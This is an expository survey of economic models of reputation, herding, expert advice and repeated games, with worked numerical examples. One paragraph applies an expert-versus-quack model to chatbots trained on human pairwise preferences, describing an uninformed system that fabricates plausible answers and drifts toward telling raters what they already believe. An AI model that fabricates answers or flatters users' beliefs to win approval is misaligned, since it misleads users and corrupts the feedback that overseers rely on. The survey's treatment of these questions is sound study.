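Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that correlation is needed only because Scharfstein and Stein fixed the prior at one special value, which is 0.50 in the share-picking example. If the first expert truthfully says "rise", the public probability of a rise becomes 0.70. A second expert whose signal is "fall" then thinks the chances are exactly even, so she is indifferent between the two reports. Any correlation makes her prefer to copy the first expert.

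If the prior probability of a rise is 0.55 instead, independent signals are enough to make the second expert repeat the first expert's "rise" against her own signal. The first expert's report lifts the probability to 0.74. The second expert's contrary signal brings it back to 0.55, so she also says "rise". The same happens at any prior above 0.50 at which the first expert is truthful.

Her choice can be bad for the client. An investment that gains 2 if the share rises and loses 3 if it falls is worth making only if the probability of a rise is above 0.60. The second expert knows the probability is 0.55 and still recommends the investment, because "rise" is more likely to be right than "fall". Someone investing her own money would have stayed out. People also copy each other when they spend their own money, as Abhijit Banerjee and others have shown, but they do so because the earlier choices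 contain good evidence about what pays.

Correlation still adds to the pressure to conform, and in some settings it is essential for herding. If experts know a lot about their own ability, some will contradict the first speaker to stand out, and they may herd only if disagreement itself looks bad. But if experts know little about their own ability, a long enough queue of them will herd even without correlation. Each informative report moves the public belief, until it favors one answer so strongly that no later speaker can be believed. The public then stops learning, and it may have settled on the wrong answer.

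### Saying "I don't know"

Some questions cannot be answered with the evidence available. An honest expert should say so, but an incompetent one would have to say the same about every question. Matthew Backus and Andrew Little studied this problem in *I Don't Know* (2020). In their model, good experts know the answer to any answerable question and recognise the unanswerable ones, while bad experts know neither the answer nor whether there is one.

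Suppose half of all experts are good, 40% of questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. If everyone were honest, then among 100 experts, 20 good ones would give an answer. The other 30 good ones and all 50 bad ones would say "I don't know", so anyone who said it would have a reputation of 30/80, or 0.375.

This honesty does not last even if answers are later checked. An uninformed expert who guesses is right half the time. Since only good experts were supposed to answer, a right guess gives her a reputation of 1. Even if a wrong guess gives her 0, she averages 0.50, which is more than she would get by admitting she doesn't know. She still does better by guessing when people expect it. If good and bad experts who lack the answer behave alike, a wrong guess shows only that she was uninformed, as an admission would have, while a right guess improves her reputation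 relative to admitting it.

The evaluator has to check afterwards whether the question was answerable. A good expert who says "I don't know" to an unanswerable question then has a reputation of 0.50, because the bad experts say it too, while answering would expose her as a bluffer, so she admits ignorance. A bad expert cannot tell which kind of question she faces. Her expected reputation is 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 if she admits ignorance and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 if she answers, so bad experts still bluff a fifth of the time in equilibrium. If the evaluator also checks whether the answer was right, the expected reputation from bluffing is only 0.20, and everyone is honest.

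In practice, an evaluator would have to ask other specialists whether anyone could have known the answer at the time, which is more work than looking up the outcome. Asking them also helps only if good experts are better than weak ones at recognising a question nobody could answer. Otherwise the evaluator learns nothing about an expert who admits to not knowing.

### Choosing between an expert and a quack

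In most of these models, the expert's payoff is the evaluator's belief itself. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) change this payoff in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* and find that honest reporting is still possible. In their model, a judge hears two speakers, an expert who knows the state exactly and a quack who knows nothing, and has to pick one. The speakers know which is which, but the judge does not. She wants to pick the expert, and each speaker wants to be picked.

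The state is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The judge has her own rough measurement, and every error within a known limit is equally likely. If the limit is 0.5 and she measures 0.2, she knows that the state lies between −0.3 and 0.7, and she can rule out any speaker who says 0.9. Both speakers announce a number at the same time.

In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random, with every value equally likely. If the judge can rule out one speaker's number, she picks the other speaker. If both numbers fit her measurement, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert.

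She might then toss a coin, but this would give the quack a reason to play safe. A message of 0 fits her measurement half the time and a message of 1 only a quarter of the time, so the quack would always prefer numbers near the middle. The equilibrium would collapse. Instead, when both numbers fit, the judge favours the more extreme one by just enough to make the quack indifferent:

| Quack's message | Chance that it fits | Chance of being picked if it fits | Overall chance |
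|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| 1 or −1 | 25% | 83% | 21% |

Exaggerating does not help the expert, even though the judge favours extreme claims. Because only the true number is certain to fit the judge's measurement, an expert who exaggerates risks being ruled out. Hörner and Onuchic prove that this risk always outweighs the small bonus she would gain from a more extreme message. In this example, the judge picks the expert 79% of the time. No more elaborate form of debate could raise that figure, and the judge could not do better by committing to a rule in advance.

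Ottaviani and Sørensen's impossibility result does not apply here because it assumes that the judge's belief about a speaker determines the reward. When both numbers fit, the judge believes the same about each speaker, so a payoff based on belief would have to treat them equally, just as the coin toss does. But a judge who has to choose between equally credible speakers can treat them differently. Whether experts can be truthful may therefore depend on why they value reputation. The earlier model suits people who value esteem in itself, while this one suits those who want to win a job or a client.

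The equilibrium's weak point is how the judge breaks ties. When two speakers are equally credible, she has no reason to prefer either, yet the equilibrium requires her to favour the one with the more extreme number in exactly the right proportion. This is less of a worry when her measurement error has a smooth distribution, so that numbers become gradually less plausible instead of suddenly impossible. The quack then reports moderate numbers more often than they are true, which gives the judge a reason to favour the speaker with the more extreme number, and the expert still tells the truth.

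The expert also reports truthfully if his information is imperfect, provided that the quack's information is a noisier version of his. If the two have independent information, the proof no longer works. The speakers' reputations before the contest affect only the quack's reports. In the example, a quack whom the judge initially thinks twice as likely as the other speaker to be the expert reports only numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, while a quack whom she distrusts uses the whole range.

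Hörner and Onuchic apply the model mainly to chatbots. Developers often train these systems by showing a person two answers to the same question and rewarding the one the person prefers. In the application, one system has access to the document or tool that the question requires, and the other can only produce something plausible. The rater knows a little about the subject. The model implies that such comparisons can be enough to make the informed system truthful, and that false answers come only from the uninformed one. In the basic version, those false answers are as varied as true ones. They shift towards what the rater already expects if correct answers are tightly clustered, or if the uninformed system starts with the better reputation.

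This works in the basic version only if raters who find two answers equally plausible prefer the less expected one. Hörner and Onuchic cite Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that answers that match the user's beliefs do better in human preference data. Raters with that preference would push an uninformed system towards telling people what they already think, even more strongly than the coin toss does.

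## Reporting to look unbiased

The earliest models of doubt about an adviser's motives describe a dishonest adviser who tells the truth to gain trust, while later models describe how an honest adviser comes to lie for fear of losing that trust.

One example works for both. An investor decides what share of her savings to put into a stock that is equally likely to rise or fall. She will wish she had invested everything if it rose and nothing if it fell. Her loss is the square of the gap between the share she invested and that ideal share, multiplied by the importance of the decision. If she invests 0.8 and the stock falls, she loses 0.64 times the importance. Her loss is smallest on average when she invests a share equal to the probability of a rise.

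### An enemy who tells the truth

In Joel Sobel's 1985 model, the adviser knows exactly what will happen and is either a friend, who wants what the investor wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Sobel assumed that friends always tell the truth. The investor sees the outcome after each decision, so a single lie reveals that the adviser is an enemy, and she ignores him from then on.

Suppose there are two decisions and the investor initially thinks the adviser is a friend with probability 0.8. An enemy has no reason to protect his reputation at the last decision, so he lies. If she still thinks he is a friend with probability 0.8, she invests 0.8 of her savings when he says "rise", the stock falls and she loses 0.64. If she had already caught him lying, she would invest half her savings and lose 0.25. His credibility is therefore worth 0.39 to him, multiplied by the importance of the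 last decision.

In the first round, an investor who expects the truth will follow his advice completely, so her loss from a lie would be 1 multiplied by the importance of that decision. The enemy tells the truth if the first decision is less than 39% as important as the second, and lies if it is more than 1.25 times as important. Between those values he randomises, and when the two decisions matter equally he lies about 83% of the time.

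An enemy therefore builds credibility by being honest on small matters, then uses it to mislead the investor on a big one. The investor benefits from his good advice in the meantime, but she may learn nothing about him from it. When the first decision is minor enough for enemies to be honest, friends and enemies give the same report, so the adviser's reputation stays at 0.8.

### Lies that look like mistakes

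An enemy in Sobel's model can lie only once, because a false report proves dishonesty. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the model to company insiders and market "gurus" whose private information is sometimes wrong. Because honest insiders also make false predictions, a false prediction no longer proves dishonesty.

Suppose the insider's signal is right 75% of the time, his reputation for honesty starts at 0.80, and investors expect a dishonest insider to reverse half of his signals and so be right half the time. A wrong prediction then lowers the insider's reputation to 0.67, whereas in Sobel's model a lie would reduce it to zero. Two correct predictions after that raise it to 0.82, slightly above where it began.

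A dishonest insider can thus alternate between deceiving investors and regaining their trust. His reputation falls on average, from 0.80 to about 0.76 after one announcement, but it never reaches zero, because an honest insider could have made the same wrong announcements through bad luck. Benabou and Laroque concluded that such people can manipulate prices repeatedly without investors ever becoming certain that they are dishonest. They argued that regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders where investors cannot easily check whether an announcement was truthful. An insider who cannot trade has much less to gain from moving the price.

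### Why an honest adviser might lie

Honest advisers have no reason to lie in either of these models. An enemy tries to mislead in both directions, so a correct prediction suggests that the adviser is honest, whether it was "rise" or "fall". Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, replaced the enemy with an adviser biased in one known direction. Such an adviser might always want the investor to buy more because he has surplus stock to sell.

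In Morris's leading example, a social scientist advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She is not racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a poor way to address racism. Racists would oppose it too, so if she reports her conclusion, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend the policy, even if she cares only about the policy maker making good decisions.

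The investor's problem shows how large this incentive can be. Signals are right 75% of the time, and half of advisers are well-meaning, meaning here that they care only about the investor's losses. There are two rounds, and the biased adviser cares equally about how much the investor puts in during each.

In the last round nobody has a reputation to protect, so a well-meaning adviser reports her signal and a biased one always says "rise". The investor invests 25% of her savings if she hears "fall", since only a well-meaning adviser would say it. If she hears "rise", she invests 75% if she fully trusts the adviser, 58% if the adviser's reputation is 0.5, and close to 50% if she hardly trusts the adviser.

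Now suppose that advisers behave in the same way in the first round. The adviser's reputation for being well-meaning, initially 0.50, then changes as follows:

| First report | If the stock rises | If the stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| "Rise" | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| "Fall" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Saying "rise" damages her reputation even if she turns out to be right, though less than if she is wrong. Saying "fall" helps her reputation even if she is wrong.

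When a well-meaning adviser's signal points to a rise, reporting it leads the investor to put in 58% instead of 25%, and the investor's expected loss on this decision falls from 0.44 to 0.22. But the adviser will then have less influence in the second round, which raises the investor's expected loss there from 0.188 to 0.206. If the two decisions are equally important, honesty is clearly better. If the second is 20 times as important, honesty reduces the investor's expected loss by 0.22 now but increases the later loss, weighted by importance, by 0.37, so the adviser says "fall". The two effects are equal when the second decision is about 12 times as important as the first.

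That is a high threshold, because an adviser keeps some influence even when the investor doubts him. Advisers may also want a good reputation to get a job or earn future fees. Morris shows that his conclusions about the first round hold whatever the reason for wanting a good reputation, and these motives would make an adviser less willing to say "rise".

### How a bigger future stake can silence everyone

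Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough to the well-meaning adviser, the investor learns nothing from the first report, even though the two kinds of adviser want different things.

Suppose the investor expects well-meaning advisers to hide half of their "rise" signals, while biased ones still always say "rise". She now puts in 55% after "rise" and 42% after "fall", compared with 58% and 25% before. A well-meaning adviser now does less harm by hiding a "rise" signal, because this raises the investor's expected loss by only 0.07 instead of 0.22. Saying "rise" also hurts an adviser's reputation more than before, because a larger share of the advisers who say it are biased.

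Biased advisers now also have less reason to say "rise". A biased adviser with a "fall" signal used to gain 0.33 in current investment by saying "rise" and lose 0.21 in later investment. Now he would gain only 0.13 and lose 0.23, so he would rather say "fall" too.

Morris proves that when reputation matters enough to well-meaning advisers, the investor ignores the first report in every equilibrium. If the report did contain some information, well-meaning advisers would sometimes have to say "rise", which they would do only if it barely hurt their reputations. That requires both kinds of adviser to say it about equally often. But then a biased adviser could raise investment with almost no harm to his reputation, so he would always say "rise". Well-meaning advisers would still say "fall" whenever their signals indicated a fall, so the two kinds could not say "rise" about equally often, as the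 argument requires.

A stronger wish to stand apart from biased advisers makes it impossible to do so, because a report affects an adviser only through the investor's beliefs. Saying "fall" dishonestly has a downside only because the investor believes it, and she believes it less the more often advisers say it dishonestly. An adviser who made the investment herself could instead invest so little that no biased adviser would be willing to copy her.

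Morris identified three effects of the investor keeping track of the adviser's reputation. Biased advisers may give less biased advice in the first round, which he calls discipline, and the investor may learn whom to trust in the second, which he calls sorting. But well-meaning advisers may hide what they know. If the well-meaning advisers still tell the truth, the investor can only gain from keeping track. If concern for the future makes the first report worthless, she gets neither discipline nor sorting, and she would be better off if she could promise in advance not to keep track.

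A longer relationship does not reliably solve the problem. An adviser who always told the truth would eventually earn a high reputation, but when many decisions lie ahead, the adviser loses little by comparison from telling a few early lies to earn it faster. Morris gives an example in which no informative equilibrium exists even though well-meaning advisers are extremely patient and biased ones extremely impatient. A similar problem arises in models of long repeated games, where a mechanic avoids recommending needed repairs so as not to look greedy.

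### What the result depends on

Morris's result depends on everyone knowing which way a dishonest adviser would lean. If equal numbers of biased advisers favoured "rise" and "fall", neither report would suggest bias, and well-meaning advisers could be truthful. This works neatly only with two possible reports, because with a wider range advisers would shift their reports towards the middle to avoid looking biased in either direction.

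Noise in advisers' information also does harm. It lets Benabou and Laroque's insiders pass off lies as mistakes, and it prevents Morris's well-meaning advisers from using correct reports to prove they are unbiased. If advisers always knew the outcome, the investor could treat any wrong report as proof of bias, and advisers who cared enough about the second round would tell the truth. An adviser who values honesty for its own sake would also be harder to silence, because she would have a reason to report her signal even when nobody believed her.

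An early version of the article, Morris (1997), also considers other kinds of dishonest or incompetent advisers. If the alternative to a good adviser is an honest but uninformed one, the good adviser wants to hide only very surprising signals, much like the experts who want to look well informed. If the alternative is both uninformed and biased, the good adviser may always prefer to tell the truth. A correct report can then count in her favour by suggesting that she had real information.

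### When both ability and motives are in doubt

*Good Lies* develops this last possibility in a two-round model. An adviser may be able or not and, independently, biased or not. After seeing whether the first recommendation was right, the client either keeps the adviser or hires another. The unbiased adviser cares only about fees, unlike Morris's well-meaning adviser. The biased one also gains whenever the client invests.

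In this model, as long as advisers' ability is in some doubt, informative equilibria always exist when advisers care strongly about their careers, because being right is evidence of ability. The collapse of communication in Morris's model therefore does not occur. Truthful reporting by everyone is possible only if career concerns are strong enough.

But if all advisers are truthful, the client cannot learn which are biased. For example, suppose 90% of advisers are able and get signals that are right 90% of the time, while the rest get signals no better than a guess. Half of all advisers are biased towards investing. The client keeps an adviser whose first recommendation was right and otherwise draws a new one at random. The table compares everyone being truthful with a case in which biased advisers recommend investing half of the times their signals point against it.

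| | Everyone truthful | Biased advisers sometimes lie |
|---|---|---|
| First recommendation is right | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| Adviser the client keeps is able | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| Adviser the client keeps is unbiased | 50.0% | 55.8% |
| Second-round adviser is both able and unbiased | 46.8% | 50.9% |

Lying makes biased advisers wrong more often, so the client replaces more of them. She learns slightly less about advisers' ability but considerably more about their bias. In the last round, biased advisers always recommend investing, which makes their advice useless, so she needs an adviser who is both able and unbiased.

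If the client gains as much from a correct investment as she loses from a wrong one, the lies reduce the value of first-round advice by a quarter and raise the value of second-round advice by about 9%. The lies make her better off only if the second decision is more than about 5.6 times as important as the first. *Good Lies* finds that lies by biased advisers improve the choice of later advisers when most advisers are able, because the client then has less to learn about ability.

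Lies by unbiased advisers are less useful. If unbiased advisers sometimes lie while biased ones tell the truth, the client never chooses better than she would if everyone were honest, because she dismisses able, unbiased advisers for being wrong.

In one exception, unbiased advisers always avoid the suspect recommendation. A patient might follow her doctor's current advice but change doctors whenever one recommends a treatment that a biased doctor would profit from. Unbiased doctors then never recommend it, even when she needs it, while biased ones sometimes do. She gets worse care today but learns something about her doctor's motives, which may be worth it if she expects more serious illnesses later. These doctors behave much like Morris's advisers, but here the patient can benefit from their avoiding the treatment because it helps her decide which doctor to keep.

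### Publishing experts' leanings

If clients could see which way each expert leaned, they would not have to infer it from the reports. Many advisory panels require members to declare conflicts of interest for this reason. *Anonymous Accountability* examines whether a panel should publish the declarations by name, keep them secret, or publish only how many members lean each way.

In the model, every expert files a named report on a question with two possible answers. She wants a reputation for ability but does not know how able she is. She also leans towards one answer and is privately worse off if she reports against it. The panel commits to a disclosure policy in advance but publishes nothing about leanings until all reports are in. The true answer eventually becomes known. Whether an expert follows her evidence when it conflicts with her leaning depends on how much reputation she can expect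 to gain by doing so.

Publishing names weakens this incentive because people can attribute an expert's report to her known leaning. In the first example, half the share-pickers are right 80% of the time and half 60%. Suppose only one in ten follows evidence against a leaning. If the public knows an expert's leaning and she goes against it, her report must reflect her evidence. Her reputation will be 0.57 if she is right and 0.33 if she is wrong, which averages 0.500. If she sides with her leaning, people attribute the report to the leaning, and her reputation stays close to 0.50 whether she is right or wrong, averaging 0.498. Following evidence against her leaning therefore raises her average reputation by only 0.002.

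When leanings are secret, people judge every report on its accuracy alone. An expert can then expect a reputation of 0.504 if she follows her evidence and 0.496 if she does not, a gain of 0.008. If all experts followed their evidence, her gain would be 0.095 under either policy. Publishing names does the most harm on panels where few experts report candidly.

The effect of publishing only the count depends on the size of the panel. The table shows a member's incentive to follow the evidence when almost no other member does, as a multiple of the incentive under named leanings.

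| Panel size | Leanings by name | Leanings secret | Count only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Very large | 1 | 4 | 5.0 |

With one expert, the count reveals her leaning. In a large panel, it reveals that someone has gone against her leaning, but not who. Suppose six of ten members lean towards "safe" but only five report "safe". At least one member must have followed evidence against her leaning, and if the product proves unsafe, all five who reported "unsafe" share the credit. This link between members' reports makes the count better than secrecy for panels of ten or more, though the advantage at ten is negligible.

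A decision maker also learns as much about the true answer from the count as from the full list of names, provided that experts report the same way under both policies. The names would show who had which leaning, but would not make either answer more or less likely. Even if the true answer never came out, the count would give members of a large panel a reason to follow the evidence when almost nobody else does, whereas the other two policies would give them almost none.

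These results concern incentives near the point where everyone reports their leaning, and those incentives do not always change what experts do. *Anonymous Accountability* identifies conditions under which experts sometimes follow conflicting evidence if the panel publishes the count but never do under the other policies. These conditions are narrow and can hold only if the average expert's signal is right less than about 72% of the time. For the share-pickers, whose average is 70%, career concerns must also fall within a small range, and the proof guarantees the result only for panels of more than 40 people. Even then, everyone reporting their leaning is also an equilibrium. The count also loses its advantage if outsiders can guess each member's leaning from her employer or past statements, which may be easy on a panel of well-known experts.

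## Reputation in long repeated games

Sobel's friendly adviser, who tells the truth whatever the payoff, is a commitment type. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed in 1982 that even a small chance of meeting a commitment type can change how everyone else behaves.

### The chain store

Both pairs started from a puzzle that Reinhard Selten published in 1978. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) says economists first observed reputation effects in this puzzle. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in one town after another a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival does, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both firms, or share the market. A price war costs the chain more than sharing, so its only reason to fight is to deter later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals, so the chain shares.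 Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the 19th town would deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. The chain should therefore never fight, and every rival should enter.

Now suppose rivals think there is a 1% chance that the chain is a type that always fights, and a rival stays out if the chance of a price war is above one half. In the last town, an ordinary chain shares the market, so the rival stays out only if the chain's reputation for toughness is above one half.

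In the second-last town, a reputation of 1/4 is enough. An ordinary chain with that reputation fights a third of the time, so the overall chance of a price war is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Fighting also raises its reputation to 1/2, which is just enough to make the last rival hesitate. The reputation the chain needs halves with each earlier town, provided that keeping a rival out gains the chain more than a price war costs it. With seven towns left, it needs only 1/128, or 0.8%. A chain with a 1% reputation therefore keeps the first 14 towns to itself without fighting.

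### A payoff that holds in every equilibrium

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1989) found a result that covers many more games and does not require working out the equilibrium. In these games, a patient player faces an endless series of short-run players, who each play once and know what happened before.

Suppose a chef decides each evening whether to buy fresh or cheap fish, while that evening's only customer decides whether to come. If she comes, he earns 1 with fresh fish and 2 with cheap fish. If she stays home, he loses 1 with fresh fish and earns nothing with cheap fish. She gains 2 from a fresh meal and loses 2 from a cheap one, so she comes only if she thinks the probability of fresh fish is above one half. If there were only one evening, he would buy cheap fish and she would stay home. If he could bind himself to buying fresh fish, she would come and he would earn 1, which is his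 commitment payoff. An inspector publishes what he bought each evening, even if nobody came.

Customers initially think there is a 1% chance that the chef is a commitment type who always buys fresh fish. Suppose an ordinary chef copies that type. Customers stay at home only if they think the probability of fresh fish is at most one half. When the inspector then reports fresh fish, Bayes' rule divides the chef's reputation by that probability, so it at least doubles. On other evenings his reputation cannot fall, because he does exactly what the committed chef would do. Six evenings with customers at home would therefore raise it from 1% to at least 64%. Customers would then expect fresh fish with a probability of at least 64%, even if they were sure that ordinary chefs never buy it, so they stay at home on at most six evenings.

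More generally, if the initial reputation is π and customers come once they expect fresh fish with probability above q, the number of empty evenings is at most ln π / ln q. In the example this is 6.6, which rounds down to six. The worst case for the chef is that all six come at the start. If his discount factor is β, his average profit per evening, with later evenings weighted less, is then

−(1 − β⁶) + β⁶

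The guaranteed average is only 0.06 when β is 0.9, but it is 0.88 when β is 0.99 and 0.99 when β is 0.999. With an initial reputation of one in a million, there could be up to 19 empty evenings, and the guaranteed average at β = 0.99 would be 0.65.

The chef could copy the committed type in any equilibrium, so he must earn at least this much in all of them. Without the committed type, a patient chef might earn anything from 0 to 1 (Li and Pei, 2020, *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*). A 1% chance that he is committed therefore rules out every equilibrium in which a very patient chef does badly. If customers expect ordinary chefs to buy fresh fish too, they come every evening even though they still see only a 1% chance that he is committed.

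The bound on the chef's profit does not guarantee good meals. Li and Pei worked out how often a patient player takes the committed action across all equilibria. By their formula, a very patient chef may buy fresh fish on as few as a third of evenings. Customers then come on two thirds of evenings and get fresh fish on half of those, which makes coming just worthwhile. The chef earns an average of 1.5 on evenings when they come, or 1 across all evenings. Subsidising the customers' alternative can help. If staying at home were worth 0.4 to a customer, she would come only if the chance of fresh fish were at least 60%, and the lowest possible frequency of fresh fish would rise to 43% of evenings.

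### When the evidence is noisy

Suppose the inspector makes mistakes, giving a good grade 80% of the time after fresh fish and 40% of the time after cheap fish. A customer who stays at home now thinks a good grade is at most 60% likely. If she thinks it is exactly 60% likely, a good grade multiplies the chef's reputation by 0.8/0.6 and a bad one by 0.2/0.4. Even a chef who always buys fresh fish therefore loses reputation on some evenings.

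The natural logarithm of his reputation still rises by at least 0.09 on average each time a customer stays at home. Starting from 1%, it can rise by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, because a reputation cannot exceed 100%, so the expected number of empty evenings is at most about 50. The chef's guaranteed average falls from 0.88 to about 0.21 at β = 0.99, and from 0.99 to 0.90 at β = 0.999. He still earns close to 1 if he is patient enough, but he must be more patient than before.

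*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a general limit of this kind. If the chef copies a type with initial reputation π, the expected number of evenings on which customers misjudge the probability of a grade by more than η is below −2 ln π / η². For η = 0.2 the limit is 230, which is looser than the direct calculation but applies to any pattern of grades.

Customers may also see no grades, only whether earlier customers came. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) considers this case and gives each customer a private signal of the player's current action. When the patient player has two actions, he can be sure of his commitment payoff only if these signals are sometimes almost conclusive. If they are, he can be sure of it even when customers see none of his past actions. If there is a limit to how convincing a signal can be, customers may learn too slowly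 for the reputation to be worth building.

### Why reputations fade

In *Imperfect monitoring and impermanent reputations*, Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson (2004) proved that noise also prevents an ordinary player from keeping a false reputation for commitment forever. Customers eventually learn that he is ordinary, and from then on everyone behaves much as if they had always known.

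To see why, suppose an ordinary chef's reputation settled permanently at 0.90. Customers would then have to stop learning anything about his type from his grades, so he would have to buy fresh fish as reliably as the committed chef. But customers who expected this would attribute a bad grade to an inspector's mistake. The chef could buy cheap fish for an evening, earn 2 instead of 1, and lose almost no reputation. He would do this repeatedly, and his grades would become worse than a committed chef's.

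If customers expect ordinary chefs to buy cheap fish one evening in ten, an extra lapse lowers a reputation of 0.90 by less than 0.01 on average. But an ordinary chef who behaves this way gets good grades 76% of the time instead of 80%. Over about 1,400 evenings, this difference would typically lower his reputation from 0.90 to 0.01.

The payoff bound still holds because it concerns payoffs discounted from the start, and the decline can come too late to affect them much. Li and Pei point out that the theorem does not establish how quickly the decline happens. If the inspector never makes mistakes, an ordinary chef may keep his reputation forever, because a single lapse would expose him.

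Reputations can last if customers have a reason to keep doubting. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model that Mailath and Samuelson published in 2001. A competent firm can work hard to improve its quality, an inept one never does, and buyers pay for the quality they expect. Each period there is some chance that a new owner, competent or inept, secretly takes over. Suppose that chance is 5% and half of new owners are competent. Even after a perfect record, buyers can be at most 97.5% sure that the firm is competent, so a bad result always hurts its reputation. There is an equilibrium in which competent owners never work hard, but if effort is cheap enough, there is also one in which they always do.

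In Mailath and Samuelson's model, if ownership never changes, competent owners never work hard in any pure-strategy equilibrium. If they did, a long run of good results would make buyers so sure the firm was competent that it could safely stop working. Buyers foresee this, and a competent firm that makes no effort is no better than an inept one, so a good reputation does not raise the price they will pay and the firm has no reason to build one. Holmström's manager, by contrast, works hard early in her career because employers value her ability even if she will later stop making an effort.

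A firm's incentive to invest also depends on the kind of news buyers get. Wolitzky describes a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) in which investment gradually affects a firm's quality. If buyers learn only from breakthroughs that prove high quality, a firm with a high reputation stops investing until its reputation has fallen far enough, then starts again. If buyers learn only from breakdowns that prove low quality, a firm with a high reputation keeps investing to protect it, while a firm with a low reputation stops investing.

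### The mechanic who avoids replacing engines

A patient chef benefits because customers suspect that he might be unusually good. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) found that a small suspicion that the player might be bad can destroy the whole market.

Each motorist's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the motorist a payoff of 1, and the wrong one gives her −2. A good mechanic has the same payoff as the motorist, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Future motorists see which repairs he made but not which ones the cars needed. If everyone knew he was good, motorists would always hire him and he would always make the right repair.

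Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that he is bad. Even if a motorist expects good mechanics to be honest, she will hire him only if she thinks the chance that he is bad is at most two thirds. Since an honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces all of them, each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. After seven replacements in a row, the odds are 128 to 99, so the next motorist might still hire him. After eight, the odds are 256 to 99, and no motorist will hire him.

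A good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and sees that the next car needs a new engine too. Replacing the engine would earn him 1 today and nothing afterwards. A needless tune-up would cost him 2 today, but it would prove that he is not the bad type, and motorists would hire him from then on. If his discount factor is above 0.75, he prefers the tune-up.

After seven engine replacements in a row, the next motorist expects a good mechanic to give her a tune-up and a bad one to replace her engine, whatever her car needs. Either repair would be wrong half the time and she would lose 0.5 on average, so she stays away. Because a seventh replacement would end his business, a good mechanic who has replaced six engines in a row would avoid replacing another, and the motorist at that point stays away as well. The same argument applies after five, four and so on, until even the first motorist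 refuses to hire him.

This version of the argument assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic once they know he is good. Wolitzky explains that without this assumption, motorists may sometimes hire the mechanic in equilibrium. Even then, the payoffs of good mechanics and their customers approach zero as the mechanic becomes more patient. Morris's well-meaning adviser also hid the truth to avoid looking biased, but here the customers stop hiring the mechanic altogether.

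### What reverses the bound

The chef could win over doubtful customers because the inspector reported fresh fish even when they stayed at home. If motorists stay away from the mechanic, he makes no repairs, so they learn nothing that could change their minds. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identified this lack of information when customers stay away as one of two main conditions for the result. The other is that every action that would attract customers can sometimes look like the work of a bad type, as an honest engine replacement does.

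The problem remains even if motorists later learn whether repairs worked, unless that information is perfectly accurate. Adding mechanics committed to honesty may not help either. In the example, motorists would always hire the mechanic if more than a third of mechanics were committed to honest repairs. But when both committed types are rare, the honest ones must be vastly more common than the bad ones to prevent the collapse, because a good mechanic still has the same reason to make a needless tune-up, which is to separate himself from the bad type.

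Luo and Wolitzky show that occasional forced hiring can restore the bound. Suppose a few motorists break down nearby and have to use this mechanic. Others can then learn from those repairs even while they stay away. If there is some chance that the mechanic is committed to honest repairs, and no other commitment type produces the same mix of repairs, a patient mechanic earns close to what he would if he could promise to be honest.

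Limiting how far back customers can see does not solve the problem. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that if motorists see a long stretch of recent history, the market still collapses, because each refusal leads later motorists to refuse too. If they see only a short stretch, they never learn enough to change their decisions, so the mechanic is not tempted to make needless tune-ups, but his reputation is useless to them.

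A customer who expects to return can accept a loss on the first visit to find out whether the mechanic is good. Suppose one company owns all the cars and hires the mechanic knowing that a good one will perform a tune-up on the first visit, whatever the car needs. The company loses 0.5 on average that day, but if the mechanic proves to be good, it can rely on honest repairs afterward. A motorist who comes only once would bear the same loss, and only later customers would benefit. Ely and Välimäki found that such market failures are avoidable when all parties have long-run interests.

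*(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting* shows that reputational incentives can be too strong even in a long relationship, unless both sides settle on extremely inefficient behaviour. In its model, a client repeatedly chooses between an expert and a safe alternative. Only a good expert can produce anything of value, but good and bad experts both want to keep the client for as long as possible.

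### A reputation for keeping promises

A chef may earn more from a reputation for honest announcements than from one for always buying fresh fish. Suppose that, when a customer comes, serving fresh fish earns him 1 on the half of days when it is cheap and loses him 1 on the half when it is expensive. He would earn 0 on average if he always bought it. If customers believed his announcements, he could promise fresh fish on cheap days and admit to serving inferior fish on expensive ones, when customers would stay at home. He would then earn 0.5 on average.

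*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a player's reputation for keeping his word. An honest player chooses what to announce and then does it if he can, while an opportunist can announce and do anything. Each customer hears that day's announcement and knows whether the player kept his earlier promises, but not what those promises were.

If the chef can always buy either kind of fish, this reputation may be worthless. In an earlier version, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) describe an equilibrium in which both types of chef announce cheap fish every day and buy it, and customers never come. If the chef promised fresh fish, the customer would conclude that he was an opportunist, because honest chefs never make that promise. If he kept it, his record would show one more kept promise, the same as if he had announced cheap fish and bought it.

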